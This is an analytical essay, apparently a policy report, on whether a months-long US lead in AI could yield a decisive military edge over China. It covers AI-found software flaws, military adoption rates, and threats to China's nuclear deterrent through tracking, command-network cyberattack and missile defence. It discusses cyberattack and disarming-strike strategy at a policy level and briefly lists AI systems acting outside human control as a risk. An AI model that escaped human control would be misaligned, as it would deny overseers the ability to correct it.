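Whoever finds a software flaw can repair it or exploit it, but repairing it ends the chance to exploit it. Suppose a rival will find the same flaw *L* months after the leader does, and the leader's side needs *p* months to repair it everywhere. If *p* is less than *L*, the repair is finished before the rival finds the flaw. Otherwise, the leader's own systems are exposed for *p* − *L* months. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws within weeks, well within the lead. An open-source project that took two years would leave its users exposed for about a year and a half, even if the lead were six and a half months.

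Fixing flaws also gives away part of the leader's advantage, because Chinese companies and ministries run Linux and many other programs that Glasswing partners maintain, and each fix protects them as soon as they install it. A government that instead kept a flaw secret in order to attack China would leave Americans exposed to anyone else who found it. A secret lead would be most valuable for software that only the rival uses, because keeping those flaws secret would not expose Americans.

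By announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic reduced its value as a weapon, because the announcement warned every government, including China's, to look for weaknesses in its own networks. Anthropic argues in *2028* that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access and could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. That is plausible, and Washington had a similar opportunity, since Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. The government later placed export controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company restored access for a group of American organisations after the government lifted the controls. Whether and how American agencies used either model is not public.

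Secrecy is even more valuable in cryptography. A software flaw gives access only until someone repairs it, but a broken cipher also exposes messages that a spy agency recorded years ago. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Switching to new algorithms won't protect the messages already collected. A country that could secretly break its rival's encryption for six months could learn things that stayed useful for much longer, provided it did not reveal this ability by acting on what it learned.

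### Whether AI favours attack or defence

TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer for Firefox, as writing that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." A developer can search its own code before release, while attackers usually have to start with the finished product. Mozilla plans to check every change as programmers submit it.

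Repairing some of a program's flaws can block a larger share of possible attacks, because one flaw is rarely enough to take over a well-built program. Firefox has several layers of protection, and an attacker generally has to get through more than one. If an attack needs a flaw in each of three layers, repairing half the flaws in every layer leaves an eighth of the possible combinations, and repairing 90 per cent leaves a thousandth. Mozilla's records also show AI models repeatedly trying one line of attack and failing because engineers had already closed off that whole class of flaw.

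Few organisations are as well placed as Mozilla. Hospitals, water companies and factories run old equipment that nobody maintains, and the NSA's December advice covers devices that their owners cannot update. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks to exploit long-neglected weaknesses in Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. Better models may also find flaws that earlier ones missed, and Mozilla does not think it has found every flaw in Firefox. AI therefore seems likely to help defenders who can repair flaws quickly, and to help attackers against everyone else. China and the United States both have many slow-moving organisations, so each would remain vulnerable to the other even if its best software became very secure.

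### What access to a network can achieve

A state that could break into many of its rival's networks for six months could steal plans, read messages and prepare to disrupt power or transport in a crisis. Turning that access into a decisive advantage would be much harder. The attacker would have to disable many military systems at once, including isolated ones running software it had never examined, and keep them disabled while defenders disconnected machines and restored them from backups. Even then, any nuclear forces the rival could still launch would limit what the attacker could demand.

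Disruption is also temporary. It would help an attacker most at the start of a war, when a few days of confusion could let ships and aircraft move unopposed, but only if those forces were ready at the same moment. Mythos Preview reached its first partners within weeks of reaching Anthropic's employees, but armed forces take far longer to adopt new software, and longer still to change how they fight.

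## The Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army: turning models into military power

Anthropic's paper *2028* claims that governments could field new AI capabilities in "weeks, not years". But it also concedes that China could gain advantages that outweigh its lag if it spread slightly weaker models through its economy and security services faster than America did. Several scholars of military technology go further and think adoption matters more than having the best model.

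A technician can install a model on a military network in weeks. Most of the disagreement is about how long an army takes to change the way it fights.

### Electricity and the slow spread of general technologies

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies shift power between countries by spreading slowly and widely. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in almost every industry, and has its full effect only once people change other things to suit it. Electricity is the standard example. Factories saved little energy by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, so electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing until the 1920s, about fifty years after the first industrial dynamo.

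*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) found similar delays in armed forces. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. If AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the machine learning advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s.

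Ding and Dafoe also predict that countries with a broad industrial base in the technology will gain most, because armies draw engineers, suppliers and ideas from the civilian economy. Britain had such a base in electricity before the First World War, while Russia depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, so general backwardness cannot easily explain its failure with electricity.

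The dates that Ding and Dafoe give also reveal a weakness in applying their theory to a short AI lead:

| Military use | First fielded | Widespread | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | 1900 | 1913 | 13 |
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914 | 14 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938 (Germany) | 20–22 |
| Electric gun firing in the British navy | Early 1870s | 1914 | Over 40 |

Ding and Dafoe cite submarines as a narrow technology that spread quickly, but the British navy adopted radio almost as fast. A single use of a general technology can therefore become common long before the technology as a whole has transformed an army. One AI application, such as target recognition, could spread decades before the 2050s, and a short lead in it might be decisive if it were powerful enough on its own. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one historical case supports only limited conclusions, and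 that new general technologies may be taking less time to produce benefits.

Even the quickest cases in the table took more than a decade. A seven-month lead is about 4 per cent of fourteen years, so a country that started seven months late but took 5 per cent less time to complete the change would finish first.

That does not necessarily favour China. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), Ding emphasises educating and training many people in the necessary skills, because past technological leaders did not always monopolise the best inventions. The Wire China summarises his conclusion that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies.

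### What an army has to change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz (2010), another political scientist, argues that armed forces can adopt an innovation only if they have the money to buy or build it and can change how they recruit, train and operate. The aircraft carrier shows why money and invention are not enough. Britain's navy invented it in 1918 but at first saw carrier aircraft as spotters for battleships, which it used better than any other navy. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare.

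Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applies this account to AI. If military AI stays close to commercial products, it will spread quickly and moving first will bring little advantage. The advantage will be larger if the most important uses come from secret military research, or if only the richest countries can afford the computing power. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since China's army can download good commercial models but the United States has far more chips to run them on.

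Horowitz also warns that leading armed forces often resist disruptive change because they already consider themselves the best. In a 2020 talk summarised by NSI (2020), he described a gap between what the American defence establishment said about innovation and what it did.

His 2018 article deals with narrow AI, systems built for one task, so its conclusions may not apply to an AI that could do a staff officer's whole job. Such a system might require less retraining of personnel, because a commander could instruct it in ordinary language. The army would still have to decide which orders the system may issue and who answers for its mistakes, and those decisions affect officers' authority, as radio did.

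### Whether AI agents speed up their own adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They divide the process by which an invention takes effect into four stages: developers create a capability, companies build products from it, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so better models remove only some of the delay.

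Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, argues that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. These figures are old by AI standards, and the newsletter also reports that use of reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. That change removed an adoption barrier that had lasted most of a year.

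AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could remove more barriers. They can write the code that connects a model to old military databases, test the result in simulations and answer users' questions. But *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) argues that much knowledge work is a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" and that AI shortens only the execution. Someone still has to choose what to build and make sure it works for the people who need it.

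Suppose a military system takes 24 months to field, of which 12 are software work and 12 are training, safety checks and agreement on who may use it. If AI agents did the software work ten times faster, the total would fall to about 13 months. To field the system within weeks, the military would also have to shorten or skip the human steps.

Armies may be more willing than companies to skip them. Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, notes in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat military AI as an exception. Sullivan argues that armies have stronger reasons to hurry, since small advantages can decide battles and taxpayers or civilians bear much of the burden of failure. In Gaza, Israel's AI tools helped raise the number of targets its forces identified from 50 a year to 100 a day, a roughly 700-fold increase. But outsiders can't check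 how many of those targets were correct, and finding more targets does not by itself win a war. Secrecy can help an army adopt AI quickly, but the army may still be slow to learn whether it works.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, most likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Even then, they expect obstacles outside the technology to remain.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

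The American military's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 is meant to make adoption as fast as Anthropic thinks possible. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, requires suppliers to be able to deploy their latest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. It accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not reliably do what people intend.

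The strategy set up seven projects and gave each six months to produce its first demonstration:

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Use agents in battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve combat simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years" |
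| Project Grant | Make deterrence more dynamic |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million staff access to leading models, at every classification level |
| Enterprise Agents | Automate office work |

A board that meets monthly can waive any rule that Congress has not written into law. Officials will also review the budgets of military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. That should help reduce the reluctance Horowitz describes, though a unit can add a chatbot to an exercise without changing how it fights. The strategy requires the department to measure how much AI is used and how it affects missions, as well as how quickly it is deployed, which would help expose such cases.

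The same document shows how slowly the Pentagon had moved. In May 2021 it had ordered its branches to catalogue their data so that others could use it. Almost five years later, the strategy gave them 30 days to hand over whatever catalogues they had, and gave officials a week to justify any refusal to share data. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, as saying the department had historically "under-deployed" AI. It also describes plans to put xAI's model Grok on classified and unclassified networks.

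The defence analyst Paul Scharre told Rodriguez in an interview that AI receives only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He calls the contest with China an "adoption competition" and expects cyber operations to change fastest, because they do not depend on moving people and equipment.

The US military already uses AI in some operations. The Maven Smart System combines data from different sensors to detect objects in real time, according to the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO. It grew out of Project Maven, which Horowitz described in 2018 as an early effort to analyse drone video automatically.

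### The dispute with Anthropic

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The January strategy required models to be free of company rules that might limit lawful military uses, and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 27 February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because of the restrictions on use in its contract.

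Less than 24 hours later, American forces reportedly used Claude as they began operations in Iran. Sullivan takes this as a sign of how deeply the military had already integrated the model. Its reported use does not show how much Claude contributed, and a campaign against Iran is a poor guide to a war with China.

The dispute shows that a military's lead in AI can be smaller than its country's. If the Pentagon loses access to the best American model, its advantage over China shrinks by the gap between that model and the best one from another American company. In mid-2026 that gap was small for general work, but in hacking it may have been most of the American lead over China. The Pentagon reduced this risk by signing contracts with four companies, but each new supplier adds integration and testing work.

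### "Intelligentized" warfare and DeepSeek

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its modernisation as a move from mechanisation to the use of networks and data, and then to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI speeds up decisions and directs more precise attacks. Its doctrine aims to paralyse an enemy by striking the sensors, communications and command centres that let enemy forces work together.

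*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 public requests that the PLA issued to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Many were for ways to counter American strengths, such as by finding ships and submarines or interfering with satellites. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The paper found no requests for major weapons.

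Later PLA requests specify particular models. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyze flight paths and images, according to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Another wanted to use DeepSeek to command a group of unmanned vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick support tighter chip controls, and they acknowledge that public requests cannot show how widely the PLA uses AI. Reuters reviewed papers, patents and tenders but also could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products (Taipei Times, 2025).

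*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of requests for DeepSeek tools in six months. The PLA's platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so fewer than one notice in 10,000 was for DeepSeek tools. Secret contracts would raise the number, but the public record is consistent with a force that is trying many tools and has not yet reorganised around any of them.

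Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts, perhaps because they react faster than state-owned ones. They also bring new problems. In February 2026 the PLA banned 100 Trust, a small company that had won some of the largest contracts, from bidding for a year because it had submitted falsified documents.

Chinese military researchers are open about the technical problems. Experts at an army academy wrote that DeepSeek's R1 was far too large for small unmanned vehicles. They considered V3 more suitable but weaker at reasoning, and it sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other institutes found that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce on a strained network, and that tests had used too few cases for reliable statistics. Some analysts also worried that open-source code would make the systems easier to attack, or that officers would no longer understand how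 a machine had reached a lethal decision.

The people using these tools are another obstacle. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA values AI decision tools partly because it sees weaknesses in its own officer corps. A tool that suggests good options could help inexperienced commanders, but they are also the least likely to notice a bad suggestion. American officers have more recent combat experience, and the Pentagon's strategy lists two decades of operational data among the country's advantages. Much of that data comes from wars against opponents with no modern navy or air force, so it may be less useful in a fight over Taiwan.

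The formula *L* + *b* − *a* shows roughly how much quick installation could matter. In March 2025, about two months after R1's release, a PLA unit asked for a training system that used DeepSeek. If suppliers then take three to six months, the PLA fields a new Chinese model five to eight months after its release (*b*). If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target (*a*) and America leads by seven months (*L*), the American advantage lasts 11 to 14 months. This estimate applies to jobs that need only software, such as translation or searching intelligence reports. Where a force needs new equipment and retrained units, *a* and *b* are each several years, and the difference between them can easily exceed the lead in models.

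### Drones and factories

Drones are the usual example of how an AI lead could become a military one. Amodei has warned that if China led in AI, it could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that a better model doesn't supply the minerals, components, factories, engineers and trained units that a drone force also needs.

China is strong in most of these. The PLA can buy from DJI, the world's largest maker of small drones, and from the robot maker Unitree, and McFaul and Bresnick found PLA units requesting both companies' products. China's control of rare earths also helps, because they are used in the magnets that electric motors need. At China's military parade in September 2025, unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets drew the most attention, according to The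 Decoder. The parade didn't show how well these systems work or how many China has.

Better software can partly make up for smaller numbers. If an army raises the share of its attack drones that hit their targets from 20 to 60 per cent, the effect is the same as tripling its fleet. But the share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so an army that starts at 20 per cent could offset at most a fivefold disadvantage through better guidance. AI could add more by choosing better targets or confusing the enemy's defences.

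The best models are also too large to run on a small drone. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link, the drone has to rely on a model that fits on its own chip, and Chinese companies are good at making small, efficient models. The United States could use its strongest models to design better drones and write their software, but it would then need factories to build them in large numbers, and China has more factories.

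### Whether Beijing is running the same race

China's main AI policy promotes the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the national AI+ programme. The plan sets targets for the adoption of smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies to these targets too, because an official can meet them by installing software that few people use.

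Open-weight models suit this policy because factories and local governments can adapt them cheaply. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the congressional US-China commission, Luong (2026) describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements that attract more users. Developers have made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Luong concludes that the open approach helps China stay close to the frontier despite its chip shortage.

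Chinese scholars know the argument for diffusion well. In March 2025 a centre at Tsinghua University invited Ding to discuss a shift from "innovation-centric" to "diffusion-driven" policy. CISS's *Technology Diffusion and National Strength* (2025) covers this shift. This interest in diffusion fits Ball's and Chan's view that Beijing is not aiming for AGI.

The two countries' goals are much closer in military affairs. McFaul and Bresnick report that Chinese leaders believe AI could help the PLA catch up with or surpass the American armed forces. Many Chinese strategists argue that whichever side is better at developing and adopting military AI will have the advantage in future wars, and the Pentagon makes nearly the same argument in its strategy.

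AI+ may also strengthen the PLA indirectly. Ding and Dafoe found that electricity increased military power partly by making factories more productive. Similarly, AI that improves Chinese manufacturing could increase the supply of drones, ships and missiles without any military programme. This route is slow, and it favours China as long as factory output limits military power. If self-improving AI arrived within a few years and could cripple an opponent through software alone, China's investment in wide adoption would not have produced its military benefits in time.

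## China's nuclear deterrent as the test of a decisive advantage

Even if AI let the United States cripple China's armed forces through software alone, China could still fire nuclear missiles at American cities. An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if the country that has it can prevent nuclear retaliation or limit the damage to a level it would accept.

On 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, explain that other kinds of superiority are not enough because the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which will run the greater risk of nuclear war. A government defending its territory or its own survival will usually risk more than one seeking a concession. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South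 Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength. But the United States still cannot make Russia or North Korea give way on matters they consider vital.

An attacker can defeat a second strike by destroying the weapons before launch, blocking the order to launch them, or shooting down the missiles in flight. AI might help with all three.

### China's nuclear forces

China has about 620 nuclear warheads, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). It had about 290 in 2019. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI also counts 620 (Choi, 2026, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*), but it relies on the same researchers, so its figure is not independent confirmation. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

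This breakdown combines entries from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026):

| Force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles in new silo fields | 320 | 150 |
| Older intercontinental missiles (DF-5) in silos | 23 | 71 |
| Road-mobile intercontinental missiles | 132 | 188 |
| Missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 |
| DF-26 regional missiles | 300 | 100 |
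| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads for missiles not yet in service | – | 19 |

The state of the new silos is the largest uncertainty. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of them, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. They can reproduce the Pentagon's warhead total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to these silos. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly, though China has probably repaired them since.

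China stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. Kristensen and colleagues expect that a nuclear attack would more likely follow a period of rising tension, when China could mount the warheads, than come by surprise while they were still in storage. They also think that no attacker could destroy every launcher, because China can hide them in tunnels across a vast mountainous area.

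### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker has a probability *p* of destroying each of *n* launchers, and the outcomes are independent. On average, *n*(1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance of destroying all of them is *p*^*n*. The table applies these formulas to a round 100 launchers and to China's 132 road-mobile intercontinental launchers.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance of destroying all 100 | Chance of destroying all 132 |
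|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 88% |

An attacker that was right 95 per cent of the time would almost certainly suffer retaliation. Even at 99 per cent, the attacker would be more likely than not to fail.

In a real attack, the outcomes would not be independent. A new decoy that fools the attacker's tracking system in one province will probably fool it in the others. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the system works and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and a 10 per cent chance that China has found a way to fool it, which lowers the chance of destroying each launcher to 59 per cent. Each launcher's overall chance of being destroyed is still 95 per cent. But the chance of destroying all 100 rises from 0.6 per cent to 33 per cent, and there is a 10 per cent chance that about 41 survive.

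Shared causes of failure therefore make both a perfect strike and a disastrous one more likely than the simple formula implies. The attacker would also have to guess that 10 per cent risk, since it cannot rehearse against China's actual forces.

### Finding mobile missiles

American satellites, aircraft and listening posts already collect more data than analysts can examine. An AI model trained on pictures of Chinese launchers, which Beijing displays at parades, could search that data quickly and narrow down where each launcher might be. In most published studies, the attacker then bombards the remaining area with nuclear warheads.

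That area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of that sighting after half an hour, roughly the flight time of a land-based missile from the United States. The circle covers about 1,260 square kilometres, although the launcher may have to stay on roads. After ten minutes, the circle covers only 140 square kilometres. Pimpale notes that a submarine could fire a missile on a low path that travels 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes.

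To keep the area small, the attacker would have to watch every launcher almost continuously. Radar satellites can do this at night and through cloud, but only if there are enough of them. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028. Pimpale expects AI to make such projects cheap enough for a disarming strike by the mid-2030s.

China could respond faster and at lower cost. It could put netting over roads, build decoy vehicles, move launchers in short bursts or, in a crisis, attack the satellites. Doubling the launchers' speed would quadruple the area to search but cause more accidents. Nine convincing decoys for each of the 132 launchers would give the attacker 1,320 targets.

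The DF-26 makes the problem worse. It can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead and reach Guam, and only about a third of its 300 launchers appear to have a nuclear role. If an attacker also had to destroy those 100 or so, a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would give it only a 10 per cent chance of destroying every launcher it targeted.

Satellites are visible, so China would have years to prepare for a new constellation, but it might never notice that the United States had become much better at analysing existing data. A short AI lead is more dangerous when it improves analysis, because the leader would need no new hardware and the follower would have no warning.

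### Tracking submarines

Submarines are usually the hardest nuclear weapons to find because seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean is noisy. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of a submarine's surface wake. Pimpale adds that satellites with lasers could detect submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather.

Continuous tracking would also take large numbers of underwater drones, which today have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Countries would have to place some sensors in waters where a rival could remove or damage them. A submarine's defenders can jam the sensors or use decoys that play recordings of its sound.

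China's submarines are much easier targets than America's. By one estimate, the first boats of the current class were about 100 times louder than the quietest Russian or American ones, though the later boats are probably quieter. On 8 March 2026, satellite images showed all six boats at a naval base or a shipyard, where an attacker could have destroyed them without AI or any advance in tracking.

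China would probably keep its submarines in protected waters near its coast during a war. Their missiles can reach the north-western United States from the Bohai Sea, but cannot reach any of the 48 contiguous states from the South China Sea. A single surviving submarine would have 12 missiles, but for now China's deterrent depends mainly on land-based missiles. China's next class of submarine, the Type 096, may be as quiet as Russia's newest boats.

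AI might not produce a breakthrough in submarine detection soon, but submarines serve for 30 to 40 years, so one could still come during a boat's lifetime. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster, a decade would bring as much progress as a century at the current pace. Winter-Levy cites the physicist Tom Stefanick's view that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least another 20 years, though this applies better to American submarines than to China's current ones.

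### Disrupting command

A cyberattack on China's nuclear command would require less hardware than any other way of disabling its deterrent. A model much better than Claude Mythos at finding software flaws might let the United States blind China's early-warning systems or stop a launch order from reaching the missile brigades. Even delaying the order would give the United States time to hunt down launchers.

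China's nuclear forces may be more vulnerable than others to losing contact with their leadership. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, controls the stored warheads and must authorise their use, so cutting it off could stop retaliation altogether.

Using a flaw against a nuclear command network would take much longer than finding it, which may take hours. The attacker would need detailed knowledge of secret systems, some of which may not be digital, and would have to stay inside them undetected until the day of the attack. It could test its software only on a copy of those systems, which would be only as accurate as its intelligence about them. China would also have its own AI looking for intruders. But AI may also bring new weaknesses, and SIPRI notes growing uncertainty about how far nuclear states are building it into their command systems.

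Some countries have arranged, at little expense, to retaliate even if their leaders are killed. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if its leadership was destroyed. China could authorise local commanders to retaliate in the same situation, but the Communist Party has always kept tight control of the country's warheads, and loosening it would raise the risk of an unauthorised launch.

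If the United States broke into China's nuclear command network to prepare for a war, it could also start one. The Pentagon thinks Beijing might consider a nuclear strike if a non-nuclear attack threatened its nuclear forces or command. A Chinese official who discovered American software in the command network could not easily tell whether it was there to spy or to prepare an attack.

### Missile defence

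If a first strike destroys most of China's missiles, defences only have to stop the rest. Suppose a strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, each launcher has one warhead, and defences stop 80 per cent of the surviving warheads. Each launcher then has a 1 per cent chance of getting its warhead through, and the chance that none gets through is 37 per cent, the same as for a 99 per cent effective strike with no defences. If defences stop 96 per cent of the surviving warheads, the chance that none gets through rises to 82 per cent. But if China launched all 409 of its intercontinental warheads before the strike hit, about 16 would get through those same defences.

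AI could predict a missile's path more quickly and help tell warheads from decoys. But it would have to learn what decoys look like from data that China has good reason to hide or falsify. A missile defense system would also need many interceptors, which must find and hit their targets in less than half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

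Pimpale argues that AI could make missile defence cheaper than attack. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI made interceptors 100 times cheaper, at $100,000 each, the attacker would run out first. The United States could then place tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. It gave up that idea in the 1990s because of the cost and has taken it up again in its Golden Dome programme.

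Pimpale's own evidence supports a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending, and production for 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The interceptor in his example would still cost $3 million to $5 million. Pimpale expects AI to cut production costs too, because engineering and testing account for most of the cost of some parts. A satellite's star tracker, for example, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. But to make interceptors cheaper than missiles, AI would also have to cut production costs by at least two-thirds.

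China can add warheads and decoys, and it has tested a weapon that travels around the world before gliding to its target, so it could approach from an unexpected direction. Even if China were seven months behind in AI, it would have years to apply cheaper engineering to its own missiles before the United States had thousands of interceptors in orbit.

### Launching before the attack arrives

A country with good early warning can fire its missiles while the attacker's are still in flight, a policy known as launch on warning. The attacker then has to destroy or disable those missiles within minutes, even if it knows exactly where they are. The Pentagon believes China is moving to this policy. China had about five early-warning satellites in early 2025. In a 2021 exercise, a Chinese missile battalion that learned it would be "killed" in five minutes launched on the spot instead of fleeing.

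China's new silos suit a policy of launch on warning because their solid-fuel missiles can launch quickly. Kristensen and colleagues caution that China may only want the option of launching fast in a crisis. Launch on warning adds little expense once the satellites and silos exist, but it leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

### Will deterrence last?

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and they returned to the claim 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. Their 2017 article "The New Era of Counterforce," about attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities, argues that accurate missiles have made hardened silos vulnerable and that better sensors are making mobile weapons harder to hide. Both trends began long before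 today's AI, which might speed them up.

Pimpale uses their work to argue that a disarming strike with small, precise warheads might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, so leaders might be less reluctant to order one. Such a strike works best against silos, whose positions are known. An attacker that had to bombard hundreds of square kilometres to hit a mobile launcher would kill far more people.

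Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, because the defender needs only a few warheads to get through, so the attacker has to succeed everywhere at once. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to fire hundreds of warheads based on a claim that nobody could test. A president might also refuse for moral and political reasons, as in the 1940s.

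Many American planners believe a strike can be useful without being perfect. Under the policy of damage limitation, losing two cities is vastly better than losing 20, so it is worth being able to destroy most of an enemy's missiles. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of China's 409 intercontinental warheads would leave about 20, and one that destroyed 99 per cent would leave about four. Most of the 409 have an estimated yield of 425 kilotons, nearly 30 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), Mao told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Whether a president would accept four surviving warheads depends on what he or she hopes to gain, which better AI cannot settle.

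China's history suggests that a country can have a very weak nuclear deterrent without falling under a rival's complete control. In the 1980s China had almost no ability to hit the United States, and as late as 2019 most of its warheads were on missiles that could not reach the American mainland. The United States did not disarm China or dictate its policies in those decades, though it had little reason to try in the 1980s, when the two countries were close to being allies.

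### Weapons nobody has thought of

A superintelligent system might find a way around deterrence that human experts have not identified. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* observes that such "wonder weapons" are unpredictable almost by definition. Proposed examples include a fully disarming cyberattack and a way to pinpoint an enemy's nuclear weapons.

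In 2025, Mitre described five problems to the Senate, drawing on a RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd: wonder weapons, shifts in the global balance of power, AI that helps amateurs build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act outside human control, and instability caused by the race itself. His example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike" that prevents the victim from striking back in cyberspace. Such an attack would, on its own, leave China's missiles in place.

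No list of countermeasures can rule out an unknown weapon. Winter-Levy accepts that AI might invent one, but points out that it would still have to obey the laws of physics. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that some of the problems in a disarming strike may be impossible for even very advanced AI to compute. A president would also find an unfamiliar weapon harder to trust, because it would have no record of working. The possibility of such a weapon is a good reason for governments to prepare for surprises, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

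Of the familiar ways to undermine China's nuclear deterrent, only better analysis of existing intelligence and cyberattacks on command systems could be developed in secret within months. New satellites, underwater drones and interceptors would take years to build in useful numbers, and China would see them coming. Unless AI also sped up manufacturing enormously, a seven-month lead would be decisive only if analysis and cyberattacks could defeat the deterrent almost by themselves.

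### The danger of a false belief

Patell and Guest warn that merely believing its deterrent was in danger could tempt China to attack. If China's leaders believed that a US first strike would destroy 95 per cent of their 409 intercontinental warheads, they would expect to have about 20 to use if they waited and all 409 if they fired first. In a crisis over Taiwan, that belief would give them a reason to launch early even if many more warheads would actually survive.

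A US president who wrongly believed that the United States could disarm China might make demands that Beijing would fight to resist. Army Technology reported that Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote a 2018 RAND paper on AI and nuclear war, warned of pressure to use AI before it is mature.

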